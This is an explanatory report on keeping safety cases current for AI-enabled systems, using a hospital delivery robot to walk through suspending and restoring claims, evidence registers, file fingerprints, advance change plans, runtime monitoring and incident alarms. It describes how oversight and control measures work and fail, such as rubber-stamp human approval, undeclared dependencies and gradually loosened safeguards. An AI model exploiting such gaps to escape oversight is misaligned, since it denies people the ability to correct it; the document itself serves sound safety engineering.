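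Stopping is not always the safest response. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that a robot might be balancing, carrying a load or supporting a person when it has to end its task. The safe response might be to put the load down, back away slowly or hold still while someone takes over. The hospital robot is on wheels and won't fall over, but if it stopped, it could block a lift doorway or a fire door. It might also be carrying a medicine that a patient needs within the hour.

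The hospital therefore has to plan how the robot ends a trip, and the plan must not rely on the claim in doubt. If someone suspends C3, the robot can drive to the nearest marked bay at normal speed, provided it doesn't pass a fire door. If someone suspends C1 because the robot has just hit a patient, driving to the bay could injure another. The robot should stop where it is, and a porter should push it out of the way. So the hospital needs at least two stopping plans, and whoever suspends a claim has to know which one to choose.

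Giving control to a person has its own dangers. A remote operator can't react in time to save someone who steps out just ahead of the robot, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends automatic protection against dangers this fast. People are better at judging unclear situations and choosing how to recover, if they have time.

An operator who takes over also needs to know what the robot was doing, what has gone wrong, which commands still work and how much time is left. It must be clear who has control, because if the robot alerts the operator and waits, while the operator assumes it is already stopping, neither acts.

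Human approval can also be a formality, so R-BED counts it as a safety control only if someone has tested it by planting errors under a realistic workload. A reviewer who approves nearly everything within seconds probably isn't checking much. If the reviewer can't block or reverse an action, R-BED treats the claim of human oversight as refuted. The hospital could test its porters this way by sending a dummy in front of the robot during ordinary escorted trips and counting how often they let go of the handle in time.

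### How does the robot get its permission back?

After the safety officer has restored both C1 and T, the hospital still has to issue a new permission with a name, a date and an expiry. Under R-BED, the permission cannot outlast the evidence it depends on. After a fault that could cause severe harm, someone outside the repair team has to confirm the repair. The organisation must also change its evaluation to catch the same fault. For example, if the robot hit someone who stepped out from behind a trolley, the engineers should add trolleys to the stopping tests.

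ACCA's trading agent got its authority back as soon as the market returned to normal. This was reasonable in the test because the cause was known and the old evidence covered the normal market. Similarly, if C1 is supported only for dry floors, the hospital can keep the robot out of block B while the cleaners mop and let it back in when the floor is dry. C1 stays supported throughout because it never applied to wet floors.

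After a collision, however, nobody knows at first whether the cause is still there. The robot might complete the next fifty crossings without incident and then meet the same kind of trolley again. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* says that a robot should resume only after the problem has been resolved and the robot's authority renewed, and that the number of automatic recovery attempts should be limited.

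ClinGuard likewise makes autonomy easier to lose than to regain. Its AI earns autonomy separately for each type of task, and an automatic cut-off can reduce it. If staff override the system's checks too often, its developers test new thresholds in the background without affecting care. Clinicians must review the new thresholds before they take effect. Wu and colleagues have demonstrated parts of this design on past patient records but not in live care.

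The hospital could also return the robot's permission in stages, as in the ARC-2 proposal described earlier. It might start with a week of escorted trips in block A. If 500 people cross the robot's path and it stops for all of them, its failure rate for similar people is at most about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. However, a careful porter may let go of the handle before the robot has a chance to stop by itself. Such a crossing doesn't show whether the robot would have stopped, so the engineers should count it as a success only if the robot's log shows that it was already braking.

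### What if people need the service?

Restrictions can harm the people they are meant to protect, and a hospital that looks only at collisions will overlook this harm. If the robot makes 60 deliveries a day and a porter needs 12 minutes for each, replacing it takes 12 hours of work a day. Without spare porters, medicines arrive late or nurses leave their patients to fetch them.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends measuring the share of trials in which a robot completes its task without an unacceptable violation, so a robot that never leaves the pharmacy scores zero. The paper also recommends separating justified interventions from unnecessary ones. If most suspensions of C1 were unnecessary, the hospital would have good reason to speed up its reviews or change what triggers a suspension.

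This is a reason not to park the robot whenever any claim is in doubt, but it is not a reason against restricting the actions that could cause harm. When C3 is suspended, the robot can still serve every ward it can reach without passing a fire door. Suspending C1 is much more disruptive, and the hospital has to compare the danger of collisions with the danger of late medicines. R-BED supports such comparisons by measuring harm against a stated baseline, which here would be delivery by hand. It does not allow an organisation to set aside an absolute prohibition for a business benefit.

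If an urgent medicine needs delivering and nobody else can carry it, a senior clinician may reasonably decide to send the robot with a nurse walking ahead to clear the corridor. The hospital should record this as an exception for one trip, leave C1 suspended, and ask why no porter was available. The cost of replacing the robot with staff is much easier to plan for before the hospital depends on it, so the hospital could make a staffing plan a condition of the robot's first permission.

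### Does every restriction need its own evidence?

If each restriction is a new claim, as Srivastava says, it seems the hospital can never finish adding restrictions. It restricts the robot because it doubts C1, but the restriction depends on the handle, the locked door and the porter. Each of these could fail and might need a further restriction.

The hospital can choose restrictions that are much easier to test than the claim they replace. C1 depends on the software detecting people of all shapes in busy corridors, while the handle only has to cut the power when somebody lets go. To meet a limit of 1 failure in 100, the handle needs 299 trials without a failure, the same number as C1, and at two minutes each they take about ten hours. As long as the handle cuts the power directly, the trials don't have to be repeated after a software update.

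R-BED distinguishes four levels of assurance for a control. A control that merely exists is at the first level, even if it looks sturdy. At the second, someone has reviewed its design. At the third, it has met preset limits in tests under realistic conditions. At the fourth, an independent party has verified the test results. A control against severe or irreversible harm has to reach at least the third level, and Srivastava expects it to reach the fourth.

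Adding controls can help less than it seems to, because the controls may not fail independently. If one fails 10% of the time and another 20%, they could fail together anywhere from 0% to 10% of the time. The door and the handle could easily fail together, because a porter in a hurry might prop the door open and tape the handle down.

The hospital should therefore test its restrictions before it needs them. If the engineers first test the handle on the day someone suspends C1, the robot has to stay parked until they finish.

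## Which software changes should suspend a claim?

A software change should suspend a claim when it alters something the claim's evidence depended on. To apply this rule, the hospital has to know what each piece of evidence depended on. A change can also affect seemingly unrelated claims.

Tim Kelly and John McDermid, of the University of York, describe the problem in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, drawing partly on discussions with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce. A safety case consists of interdependent requirements, arguments, evidence and background assumptions, so changing one part may force changes in several others, which they call a "ripple effect".

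Their solution is to record the links between the parts of the argument and follow them after each change. A doubt about a test result affects the claims above it, just as the missing wheelchair trials affected first C1 and then T. A doubt about an assumption also affects the claims below it, because they relied on it too. If the hospital raises the robot's top speed, it has to check every claim that assumed 1.0 m/s, but it can skip any claim that no link reaches.

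The links show only where a change might have an effect. Kelly and McDermid deliberately mark every claim the change could affect, and an engineer then decides which ones it does affect. They advise the engineer to record the reason for each "no impact" decision, since a wrong one ends the search too early.

In one example, a reactor's protection system has to respond within 5 seconds. An analysis of the code gave a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests took 2.4 seconds. Engineers then discover a flaw in the analysis tool. They can no longer rely on the 2.7-second figure, but the tests still support the 5-second claim with 2.6 seconds to spare. They should still repeat the analysis, because the claim now rests on one line of evidence instead of two. If the corrected tool gave 2.9 seconds, they would change the worst-case claim from 2.7 to 2.9 seconds and keep the 5-second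 claim as it is.

The method works only if engineers have recorded the right links. Safety diagrams usually connect claims to evidence but leave out many links between pieces of evidence. For example, new failure data for one component may change a calculation for the whole system.

Marking everything that a change might affect also creates a lot of work. According to *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025), Cârlan et al. found that engineers maintain safety cases largely by hand and that their impact analyses tend to be too pessimistic. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose sorting claims after a change into valid, invalid and uncertain, and estimating in advance the cost of renewing the evidence for each. They have built only the design-stage part of their framework.

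### R-BED's register of evidence

R-BED tries to reduce the work by matching the response to the change. Its Evidence Validity Register has a record for each piece of evidence that a claim or permission relies on. Each record holds:

- the claim, the owner, and links to the test results
- the exact configuration tested, including the AI model, prompts, tools, permissions, data and safety controls
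- the test conditions, the date and the uncertainty in the result
- a review date and, if needed, a final expiry date
- the changes that would invalidate the evidence, and the reassessment they would require
- the permissions that rely on the evidence, and the components it depends on

Each dependency is rated critical, relevant or peripheral. When a component changes, somebody also rates the size of the change, and the two ratings together determine the response. Srivastava suggests these defaults:

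| Dependency | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms that the evidence still holds. "Retest" means nobody may use the evidence for new decisions until someone has repeated the test. "Invalid" means the evidence no longer supports the claim.

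Six rules, E1 to E6, govern the register:

- **E1:** Only declared dependencies count. If a record declares none, any change larger than a patch requires a retest.
- **E2:** A claim returns to "Unresolved" when its evidence becomes invalid. If the evidence needs a retest, the claim stays supported until a stated deadline.
- **E3:** When a permission relies on evidence that has become invalid or needs a retest, the person responsible must review the permission. The register doesn't make that decision.
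- **E4:** A permission cannot outlast the final expiry date of any evidence it relies on.
- **E5:** A supported claim about severe or irreversible harm needs at least one record in the register, and expired evidence cannot support it.
- **E6:** The method does not model the build-up of many small patches, so each organisation should set its own limit.

E1 catches an empty list of dependencies but not an incomplete one. If the engineers list three of the four components that C1 depends on, the record looks complete, and a change to the fourth has no effect on the record.

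The gap in E6 is also serious. Suppose C1 lists the motor settings as a "relevant" dependency, and the robot stopped at least 8 centimetres short of the dummy in every test. The supplier then issues nine patches, each adding 1 centimetre to the stopping distance. Under the table, each patch has "no effect", although by the ninth the robot could touch someone. The hospital can avoid this by comparing each new version with the version the engineers tested, not with the previous one.

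The hospital should rate each software change by how it could affect the claim, rather than rely on the supplier's rating. A supplier may call a release "minor" because the menus look the same, even if it contains a new method of detecting people.

Srivastava applies the table to four changes in the invented refund agent. A small patch to the prompt affects none of the agent's four evidence records. A major change to the AI model invalidates one record, requires a retest for another and a review for a third, and does not affect the fourth. Srivastava chose the dependency ratings to reproduce results he had already published, so the example shows how the table works but not whether real teams would rate their dependencies correctly.

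### Fingerprints of files

Software can do part of this checking automatically by comparing fingerprints, or hashes. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file's contents. The chance that two different files share a code is negligible, even if they differ by only one character. The engineers store the fingerprints of the files they tested, and a program later compares them with those of the installed files. This avoids the problem with patches because the comparison is always with the tested version.

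The difficulty is choosing which files to include. The code that brakes the robot may be unchanged while the code that tells it when to brake is new. *Assay* deals with this by giving each module, or folder of code, a combined fingerprint. If module m uses modules a and b, then

H(m) = hash(h(m), H(a), H(b))

where h(m) is the fingerprint of m's own files. H(a) and H(b) already include whatever a and b use, so a change anywhere below m also changes H(m). A claim is fresh if the combined fingerprint of every module it covers is the same as when somebody checked the claim. Otherwise it is stale.

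The developers compared this method with two simpler ones on five public software projects. They made one claim per module, picked modules at random as if somebody had edited them, and counted the claims that each method marked as stale. With four edited modules:

| What the fingerprint covers | Claims to check again | Necessary checks missed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole project | 100% | None |
| Only the module itself | 2% to 57% | 23% to 68% |
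| The module and everything it uses | 8% to 82% | None |

The range in the last row reflects how the projects are built. In the project with the lowest figure, hundreds of small examples use one central package, so a random edit usually affects little else. Tracking dependencies saves much less work in projects where most modules depend on each other.

The "none" in that row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the developers decided which checks were necessary using the same map of dependencies as the method, so the method could not miss any. For most programming languages, *Assay* builds the map by searching the code for certain patterns, and it can overlook modules loaded only while a program is running. The edits were also random, whereas real programmers tend to change some parts far more often than others.

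### How often do people leave out a dependency?

In *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026) measured the problem that the *Assay* experiment could not. They studied 714 public projects that use Data Version Control (DVC), a tool that runs the steps of an AI project, such as preparing data, training a model and evaluating it. Developers list what each step depends on, and DVC repeats a step only if something on the list has changed.

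This definition of valid evidence is stricter than the one in *Assay*. An authorised party must have signed the record, the result must be a pass, and the record must not be too old. The intended use and the rules for the check must also be unchanged, and every declared dependency must have the same fingerprint as before. Even then, reusing the evidence is safe only if the set of declared dependencies, D, contains everything that could change the result, D*.

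Mukhopadhyay and Nalla built a release check that enforces the definition and tested it with nine kinds of bad evidence, such as altered records and results from another system. The check stopped eight of them. It missed a fairness test result that depended on how a patient or customer group was defined. Nobody had declared that dependency, so the old result still passed after the group's definition changed.

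They then replayed 38,083 saved changes from the 714 projects. At each one, they worked out which steps DVC would have repeated and compared these with the code and settings that each step appeared to use. Relying on the declared lists avoided 83.4% of the work. But in 3.3% of the changes, DVC would have reused at least one result after something it depended on had changed. This happened at least once in 31% of the projects.

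Evaluation steps were affected most. They made up 15% of all steps but produced 29% of the outdated results. This matters because evaluation results are the ones people use as evidence.

One of the projects was the system that Cook County, Illinois, uses to estimate home values for tax purposes. In January 2024, a developer corrected one line in the script that calculates how fair the valuations are. The script was missing from the declared list, so DVC would have reused the old fairness figures. The team added its scripts to the lists that August. The researchers found outdated results in 83 of the 264 changes made before the scripts were added, and in none of the 141 made afterward.

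Most projects could have avoided outdated results with little extra work. When Mukhopadhyay and Nalla automatically added all the code that each step imports, the share of changes with outdated results fell from 3.3% to 0.4%, and the method still avoided 81.6% of the work. A more cautious rule, which repeated every step whenever an undeclared file changed, also reached 0.4% but avoided only 45.3% of the work.

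These figures come from public projects, including many student and personal ones, and companies may keep better or worse lists. The count also leaves out dependencies that a program can't find by reading the code. Including changes to the surrounding software, such as a new version of a shared library, raises the 3.3% to 13.2%, though many of those changes may not have affected the results.

### What can't a fingerprint show?

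A fingerprint shows that a file has changed but not whether the change matters to safety. The fingerprint changes whether a programmer corrects a spelling mistake in a code comment or halves the distance at which the robot brakes.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla checked 40 of their outdated results by hand. The undeclared dependency was real in 36 cases. In 22 of those, the change made no difference to what the step did, and in the other 14 it could plausibly have altered the result. They also tried to rerun 40 of the affected steps to see whether the results changed. They could reliably compare only three, one of which gave a different result. Most of the others would not run, often because files or software were missing.

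Even a different result may not matter to safety. If the robot used to stop 60 centimetres from the dummy and now stops at 58, C1 still holds. An engineer has to judge whether a change matters, although software can help by ignoring edits to comments and formatting.

An unchanged fingerprint doesn't guarantee safety either. The original tests may have been poor, or the hospital's floors and patients may have changed since. The hospital also has no fingerprint to check when the software runs on another company's computers, as with the outside AI models that Lee and colleagues describe. It would then need to run regular tests itself and have a contract that requires the supplier to announce updates.

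Fingerprints are therefore best for deciding when to suspend a claim. A person should decide when to restore it.

### Updating the robot from 4.2 to 4.3

Suppose the engineers have finished their trials, including those with wheelchairs, and the safety officer has accepted C1, C2, C3 and T for software 4.2. The supplier then releases version 4.3, which changes only how the robot detects obstacles.

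All three supporting claims list "software 4.2" among their qualifications, so the update suspends all of them if that qualification is read literally. The hospital can avoid this if the register lists the parts of the software that each claim depends on and the safety officer agreed in advance that a claim may carry over to the new version when those parts are unchanged.

| Claim | Software it depends on | After the update to 4.3 |
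|---|---|---|
| C1: stops before touching a person | Obstacle detection, braking | Suspended |
| C2: operator can halt it within 5 seconds | Remote commands, motor control | Stands |
| C3: parks clear of fire doors | Alarm response, stored map, motor control | Stands |
| T: acceptably safe without an escort | Everything that C1, C2 and C3 depend on | Suspended |

Under R-BED's defaults, if somebody rated 4.3 as a major change, the evidence for C1 would become invalid and the claim's status would change to "Unresolved". If they rated it as a minor change, C1 would need a retest because obstacle detection is a critical dependency, but it would stay supported until the retest deadline. A hospital should not allow this for a claim that protects people from collisions.

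If the supplier writes in the notes for 4.3 that the update helps the robot see people in dark clothing, the hospital has a reason to doubt C1 under 4.2 as well. Staying on 4.2 would then not be enough to keep C1 supported.

C2 shows what can go wrong when nobody has declared a dependency. Suppose the new detection software needs much more computing power and shares a processor with the program that receives the operator's commands. The command program's fingerprint is unchanged, but a halt that used to take 3 seconds now sometimes takes 6. C2 is now false, but the register still lists it as supported. Searching the code for imports would not reveal the problem, because neither program uses the other.

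The engineers could look for such surprises by timing a few halts after every update, even when C2 seems unaffected. A single test would reveal the problem if every halt were now late, but if only 1 in 20 were late, 20 tests would still miss it about 36% of the time.

If the engineers can't repeat every test, they can retest a random share of the claims that seem unaffected. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla give a formula for this. If they retest a share r of these claims after each release, and a retest always exposes the fault, then the chance that the fault survives n releases is

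(1 − r)^n

If engineers retest 10% of reused steps at each release, a missing dependency has a 35% chance of going unnoticed through ten releases. When they find one, they should check for others instead of adding only that one to the list. In the replay of the DVC projects, retesting 10% of reused steps and adding each missing dependency when it was found removed only 22% of the changes with outdated results. Switching a project to automatic dependency lists after the first discovery removed 55%.

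If the hospital doesn't want to wait for new tests of C1, it can reinstall 4.2. The fingerprints will match the tested version again, so the safety officer can restore C1 quickly, provided nothing else has changed and the supplier's notes give no reason to doubt 4.2. But the hospital would lose any security fixes in 4.3.

### What happens when reviews fall behind?

So far the hospital has had only one update to deal with. Suppose instead that it runs several kinds of robot and receives 2 releases a week. Each release affects 6 claims, and each claim takes 5 hours to review:

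2 × 6 × 5 = 60 hours of work a week

If the reviewers have only 40 hours a week, they can finish 8 of the 12 reviews, so the backlog grows by 4 each week. After ten weeks, the hospital has 40 unfinished reviews, or five weeks of work.

The reviewers could skip outdated versions and review only the latest one. The backlog would then stop growing, but the robots might still never get their permission back. The reviewers have 20 hours between releases, which is enough to review 4 claims. If every release affects the same 6 claims, the next release would suspend all 6 again before the reviewers finished, and a top claim that needs all 6 would never have support.

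Britto (2026), in *Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development*, expects a similar bottleneck in companies where AI writes much of the software. Britto, who works at the telecoms company Ericsson, argues that companies should automatically identify which evidence is out of date after each change and which they can still use. The paper sets out a research agenda, and nobody has built the complete system it describes.

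The hospital has several ways to reduce the work. The effects in this table are invented:

| Remedy | Effect | Hours a week | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 reviews of 5 hours | 60 | The backlog grows. |
| Finer dependencies | Each release affects 4 claims, not 6. | 40 | A missing dependency leaves a false claim in place. |
| Fewer releases | One larger release a week affects 8 claims. | 40 | Repairs arrive later. |
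| Automated retests | Each review takes 3 hours, not 5. | 36 | The tests may not cover what has changed. |
| Changes agreed in advance | Half of the reviews take 1 hour. | 36 | A change may fit the plan and still cause harm. |

Finer dependencies are a good place to start because software can find many of them automatically, as the study of DVC projects showed. They help less if most parts of the robot's software depend on each other. In this example, finer dependencies alone would still leave enough work to fill all 40 hours, with no time for an urgent review after a collision, so the hospital would need a second remedy. Adding automated retests reduces the work to 24 hours.

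Automated retests are most useful for checks that don't need the robot to move. The engineers could record the robot's sensor data during the crossing trials and run it through each new version overnight. If 4.3 detects the dummy later than 4.2 did, they know at once that something is wrong. But a good result doesn't replace real crossings, because the robot might brake or steer differently under the new software. To meet C1's limit for people on foot and for wheelchair users, they need 598 clean crossings, which take about 20 hours at two minutes each.

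Installing fewer releases also means running fewer of these trials. The hospital can keep the robots on the last approved version and install a new one only after its reviews are complete. With 40 hours a week for reviews and 30 hours needed per release, it could install four of the six releases that arrive every three weeks without suspending any claims. It would still need a faster route for urgent repairs.

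Whatever the hospital chooses, it needs a rule for what to review first. For monitoring work, Srivastava suggests putting the most serious possible harms first and setting aside some time for random checks. Work that nobody has time for goes on a list for senior managers, and nobody may lower its priority to make the backlog look smaller. The same rule would suit claim reviews, though Srivastava has not tested it. It is also unknown how much work it takes to keep R-BED's records up to date in a large organisation.

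### Changes agreed in advance

Medical regulators already let manufacturers agree some changes with them in advance. In the United States, a manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan when it asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a device. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026), the plan lists the expected changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and how they could affect safety and effectiveness. The FDA formalised the system in December 2024. In 2023, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published principles that require the changes to be clearly defined, verifiable and consistent with the device's original purpose.

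Few manufacturers seem to have used these plans so far. Khan and Saeed cite a study that found limited uptake among AI-enabled devices the FDA authorised in 2024. The FDA formalised the system that year, so the finding may not reflect present use.

A plan also covers only the changes that somebody thought of. *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software* (Liu, 2026) gives an example of a problem found outside the planned process. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program from the company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Independent researchers tested it at one medical centre and found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Epic later replaced the program. Liu, a legal scholar, argues that somebody must have a duty to respond to such findings within a set time,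 even if they don't fit any planned change.

Similarly, under the European Union's AI Act, a high-risk AI system must go through a new conformity assessment (the check that it meets the Act's requirements) if the provider makes a "substantial modification" to it. Roughly, a substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Changes that the provider defined and documented in that assessment do not require a new one.

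The Act doesn't specify how detailed such a plan has to be. Khan and Saeed propose that, until there are official standards, retraining a medical AI system should count as a substantial modification if it alters the clinical performance described in its documentation. This interpretation isn't settled law. Article 96 of the Act requires the European Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification, and *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank CERRE, reported that these were still in preparation.

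The requirements for high-risk systems have also been delayed, to 2 December 2027 for systems classified by their use and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by product regulation, such as medical devices (law firm Barnes & Thornburg, *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*).

The hospital could make its own agreement with the robot's supplier. For example, it could let the supplier adjust the detection software within stated limits if the new version first completes 299 clean crossings with people on foot and 299 with wheelchairs on a test robot. Someone outside the supplier's team would check the results, and the hospital would then install the update and change the version number in C1. C1 would not have to be suspended, because the evidence for the new version would be ready before the robot started using it.

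The agreement should also say what it does not cover. A new type of sensor would need a full review, and so would any update that the supplier installed before finishing the tests. If a robot running an approved update nearly hits someone, the hospital should suspend C1 even if the supplier followed the plan exactly.

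## How can a change in the operating environment be noticed in time?

The hospital can detect new software by comparing its version number with the one it tested, but no version number changes when builders move a wall, a children's clinic opens in block B, or visitors start using the service corridor as a short cut. The fingerprints of the robot's files stay the same after such changes, even though the tests behind C1 may no longer match the place where the robot works.

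The people who make these changes seldom know that a safety case depends on what they are changing. A builder, for example, has a drawing of the new wall but has never heard of C1. Other changes have no clear date, such as corridors getting slightly busier every month.

In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), Denney, Pai and Habli proposed "dynamic safety cases", in which engineers connect the safety argument to measurements from the running system and revise the argument when the measurements stop matching it. Buysse, Tloul and colleagues note in *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (2025), a paper on robots that work alongside people, that practical applications are still scarce.

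The hospital can check its written assumptions against live data and count safety-related events. It can also give each claim an end date, in case both checks miss a change.

### Checking written assumptions against live data

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, use the safety case to decide what to monitor, whereas engineers often monitor whatever data a system happens to record. They go through the argument one element at a time and ask what could foreseeably defeat it in service. For each answer, they write down what to monitor, how to judge the result, and what should trigger a response.

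Hawkins and Ryan Conmy use the example of the part of a self-driving car that detects objects. One claim is that the test cases are sufficient for the conditions the car will meet. That claim is in doubt if the real conditions differ from the predicted ones, so somebody has to record the real ones. Another claim is that the test vehicle represents the car on the road. That claim is in doubt if a workshop modifies the car, so somebody has to read the workshop's change reports. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy count such procedures as monitors, just like physical sensors.

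Jaradat (2018), in *Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases*, similarly stores the limits that engineers assumed during design and compares them with operating data. For the robot, the list might begin like this:

| Assumption behind C1 | What to monitor | What suspends C1 |
|---|---|---|
| Walls and doors are as they were during the tests. | Building work orders; the robot's scans compared with its stored map | Work on a corridor the robot uses, or a mismatch that persists |
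| The people who cross are adults. | Ward moves; a weekly count in each corridor | A children's clinic opens on the route |
| Visitors don't deliberately jump in front of the robot. | Staff reports | One credible report |

This method finds only changes to assumptions that somebody wrote down. For example, if nobody recorded that the walls have to be solid, nobody will check the work orders for glass.

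### Has the vehicle left its operating domain?

A vehicle can measure some conditions itself, such as rain, light and its own speed. Software can compare these measurements with the limits of the operating domain and stop the vehicle safely when one falls outside them. The evidence for the tested conditions remains valid while the vehicle is outside the domain, as it did for ACCA's trading agent when the market was disrupted.

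In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) work through the safety argument for automated trucks that drive between logistics centres. The trucks' operating domain includes motorways and slip roads but excludes heavy snowfall. The top claim is that a truck doesn't cause unreasonable risk when it leaves this domain. For this claim to hold, the truck has to measure the conditions correctly, recognise that they are outside its limits, and carry out a manoeuvre to reach a safe state. The general template for the argument lacked the claim about the manoeuvre, and Loba and colleagues point out that such a gap is a reason to correct the template too.

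After launch, the manufacturer might track how often the trucks fail to detect snowfall. If the rate exceeds its threshold, engineers look for the cause. They may find that the threshold was based on a poor assumption and recalibrate it. But if the trucks can't recognise heavy snow, they may keep driving through it without starting the manoeuvre. The engineers would then have to narrow the domain or change the sensors, and revise the argument to match.

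A truck cannot count the snowfalls it misses, so the manufacturer needs a separate source for that count, such as weather records. Loba and colleagues use the trucks as an illustration and report no results from the road.

In a domain with fixed limits, light drizzle and rain just below the limit also count as equally safe. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) instead calculate a confidence score for a self-parking car. They use a network of conditional probabilities to combine how well the training data cover the relevant situations, how uncertain the object detector is, and the current weather, light and speed. The score can therefore fall when it starts to rain, even though the software is unchanged.

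They demonstrated the score in a driving simulator but did not report testing whether it fell before the detector missed a pedestrian. They also used software to learn the domain's limits from simulated trips, but two of the published rules conflict. In the same light and fog, one rule puts a car travelling at 60 km/h outside the domain, while the other puts it inside if rainfall is below a limit. Learned limits like these should be checked before a car relies on them.

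### Safety indicators and the taxiing aircraft

A safety indicator consists of a measured quantity, a threshold and an amount of exposure, for example "at most 1 late halt in 100 attempts". Each indicator belongs to a claim, and a result beyond the threshold is a reason to doubt that claim. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires such indicators, according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024). Some indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions, and others count early warnings, such as obstacles the robot detected late.

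Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, use indicators to revise an estimate of risk. Their example is an aircraft that taxis by itself. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from optical sensor data, and a controller keeps it near the centreline of the runway. They set a target that the aircraft runs off the side of the runway at most once per million taxi operations, and work out what each safeguard has to contribute.

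One safeguard disconnects the neural network when the aircraft strays too far. In the example, it worked in 24 of 32 flight tests on a wet runway at dusk, which gives an estimated reliability of 75%. The safeguard's indicator allows at most 2 failures in 10 taxi operations.

Once the aircraft is in service, operators let it stray further before the safeguard acts, because this frees the runway sooner. The safeguard then fails, by its original definition, in 4 of 10 operations. If it worked s times in t tests and y times in n operations, the new estimate is

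(s + y) / (t + n) = (24 + 6) / (32 + 10) ≈ 71%

Denney and Pai also raise their estimate of how often the runway markings are hard to see, from 5% to 6.7%. With both changes, the calculated chance of an overrun rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000. The risk stays in the category "low", so a manager who looked only at categories would miss the increase, but the ratio of the new risk to the approved risk, 1.49, shows it. If the operators also delay emergency braking, the chance rises to about 24 in 100,000, or 15 times the approved risk, possibly before any aircraft has left the runway.

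Denney and Pai call this gradual loosening of safeguards "practical drift". They distinguish it from drift in the environment, which would show up in figures such as the one for the runway markings, but the same calculation handles both.

The example shows how a series of small changes can add up to a large risk before an accident happens. Its numbers are illustrative, so it doesn't show that the method would give a correct warning on a real runway. The indicator is also very sensitive to chance. A safeguard that still worked 75% of the time would fail more than twice in 10 operations about 47% of the time, so one bad result is weak evidence that anything has changed.

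Pooling old and new results causes the opposite problem when the environment changes suddenly. Suppose the robot has stopped correctly in 2,000 crossings and then fails in 5 of the next 100. The pooled failure rate is 5 in 2,100, or about 0.24%, which is well within C1's limit of 1% even though the recent rate is 5%.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, therefore give bad results extra weight. They tested their method on software that detects traffic cones, in windows of 10 camera frames. A frame counts as a violation if the software misses at least half of the nearby cones. With r good frames and s bad ones, the window gives

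- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Ten good frames give a belief of 0.83 and leave 0.17 as uncertainty, because ten frames are little evidence. Confidence in the claim rises gradually over good windows but falls at once after a violation. In the simulation, belief dropped when the software missed several cones, and then rose again slowly.

The simulator provides the position of every cone, whereas a car on a real road would need another way to detect what it had missed. The method also assumes that successive windows are independent, although they may show the same cones. Herd and colleagues plan to relax this assumption.

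### How long does an alarm take to detect a change?

Suppose the hospital accepts 1 incident per 1,000 trips, where an incident might be a stop uncomfortably close to someone. An alarm sounds if there are 4 or more in 1,000 trips. If incidents occur independently and λ is the number expected in 1,000 trips, the chance of an alarm is about

1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6)

When nothing is wrong, λ = 1 and the alarm sounds in about 2% of periods. If the true rate triples, λ = 3 and the alarm still sounds in only about 35% of periods. In the other 65%, the hospital sees three or fewer incidents and carries on as before.

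At 60 deliveries a day, 1,000 trips take about 17 days. The hospital can choose a more sensitive alarm, but it pays for this with false alarms:

| Alarm sounds at | False alarms | Chance of detecting a tripled rate in one period | Average time to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 incidents | About 6 a year | 80% | 21 days |
| 3 incidents | About 2 a year | 58% | 29 days |
| 4 incidents | About 2 in 5 years | 35% | 47 days |
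| 5 incidents | About 1 in 12 years | 18% | 90 days |

Counting incidents over a longer period gives clearer results but delays them. If the hospital counts over 3,000 trips and sets the alarm at 8 incidents, it detects a tripled rate 68% of the time, with a false alarm rate of about 1%, but each count takes 50 days.

Counting works much less well for rare, severe harms. Suppose the hospital accepts one serious injury per million trips. The robot makes about 21,900 trips a year, so a million trips would take 46 years. Even if the injury rate tripled, the hospital would expect only one injury in 15 years, and that injury would probably be the first sign of the change. A year without an injury rules out only rates above about 137 per million trips, at 95% confidence.

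The hospital therefore has to count near misses, which are common enough to measure. But it doesn't know how many near misses correspond to one injury, and a change in the building could alter that number. Denney and Pai acknowledge similar doubts about quantifying rare events and see the risk ratio as a partial answer, since it compares two estimates instead of relying on either alone. For the most serious harms, the hospital should act when an assumption fails and not wait for a count to confirm the danger.

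### Expiry dates for changes that nobody detects

Some changes don't show up in work orders, sensor readings or incident counts. The hospital can limit how long these changes go unnoticed by setting a date after which it stops relying on a claim unless someone has rechecked it. The register that stores the evidence can also hold these dates.

If changes happen at random times and every review finds them, a change goes unnoticed for half the interval between reviews on average, and for the whole interval at worst. C1's 598 crossing trials take about 20 hours, so the choice looks like this:

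| Time between reviews | Average delay | Longest delay | Trials per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 weeks | 1 month | 240 hours |
| 6 months | 3 months | 6 months | 40 hours |
| 12 months | 6 months | 12 months | 20 hours |

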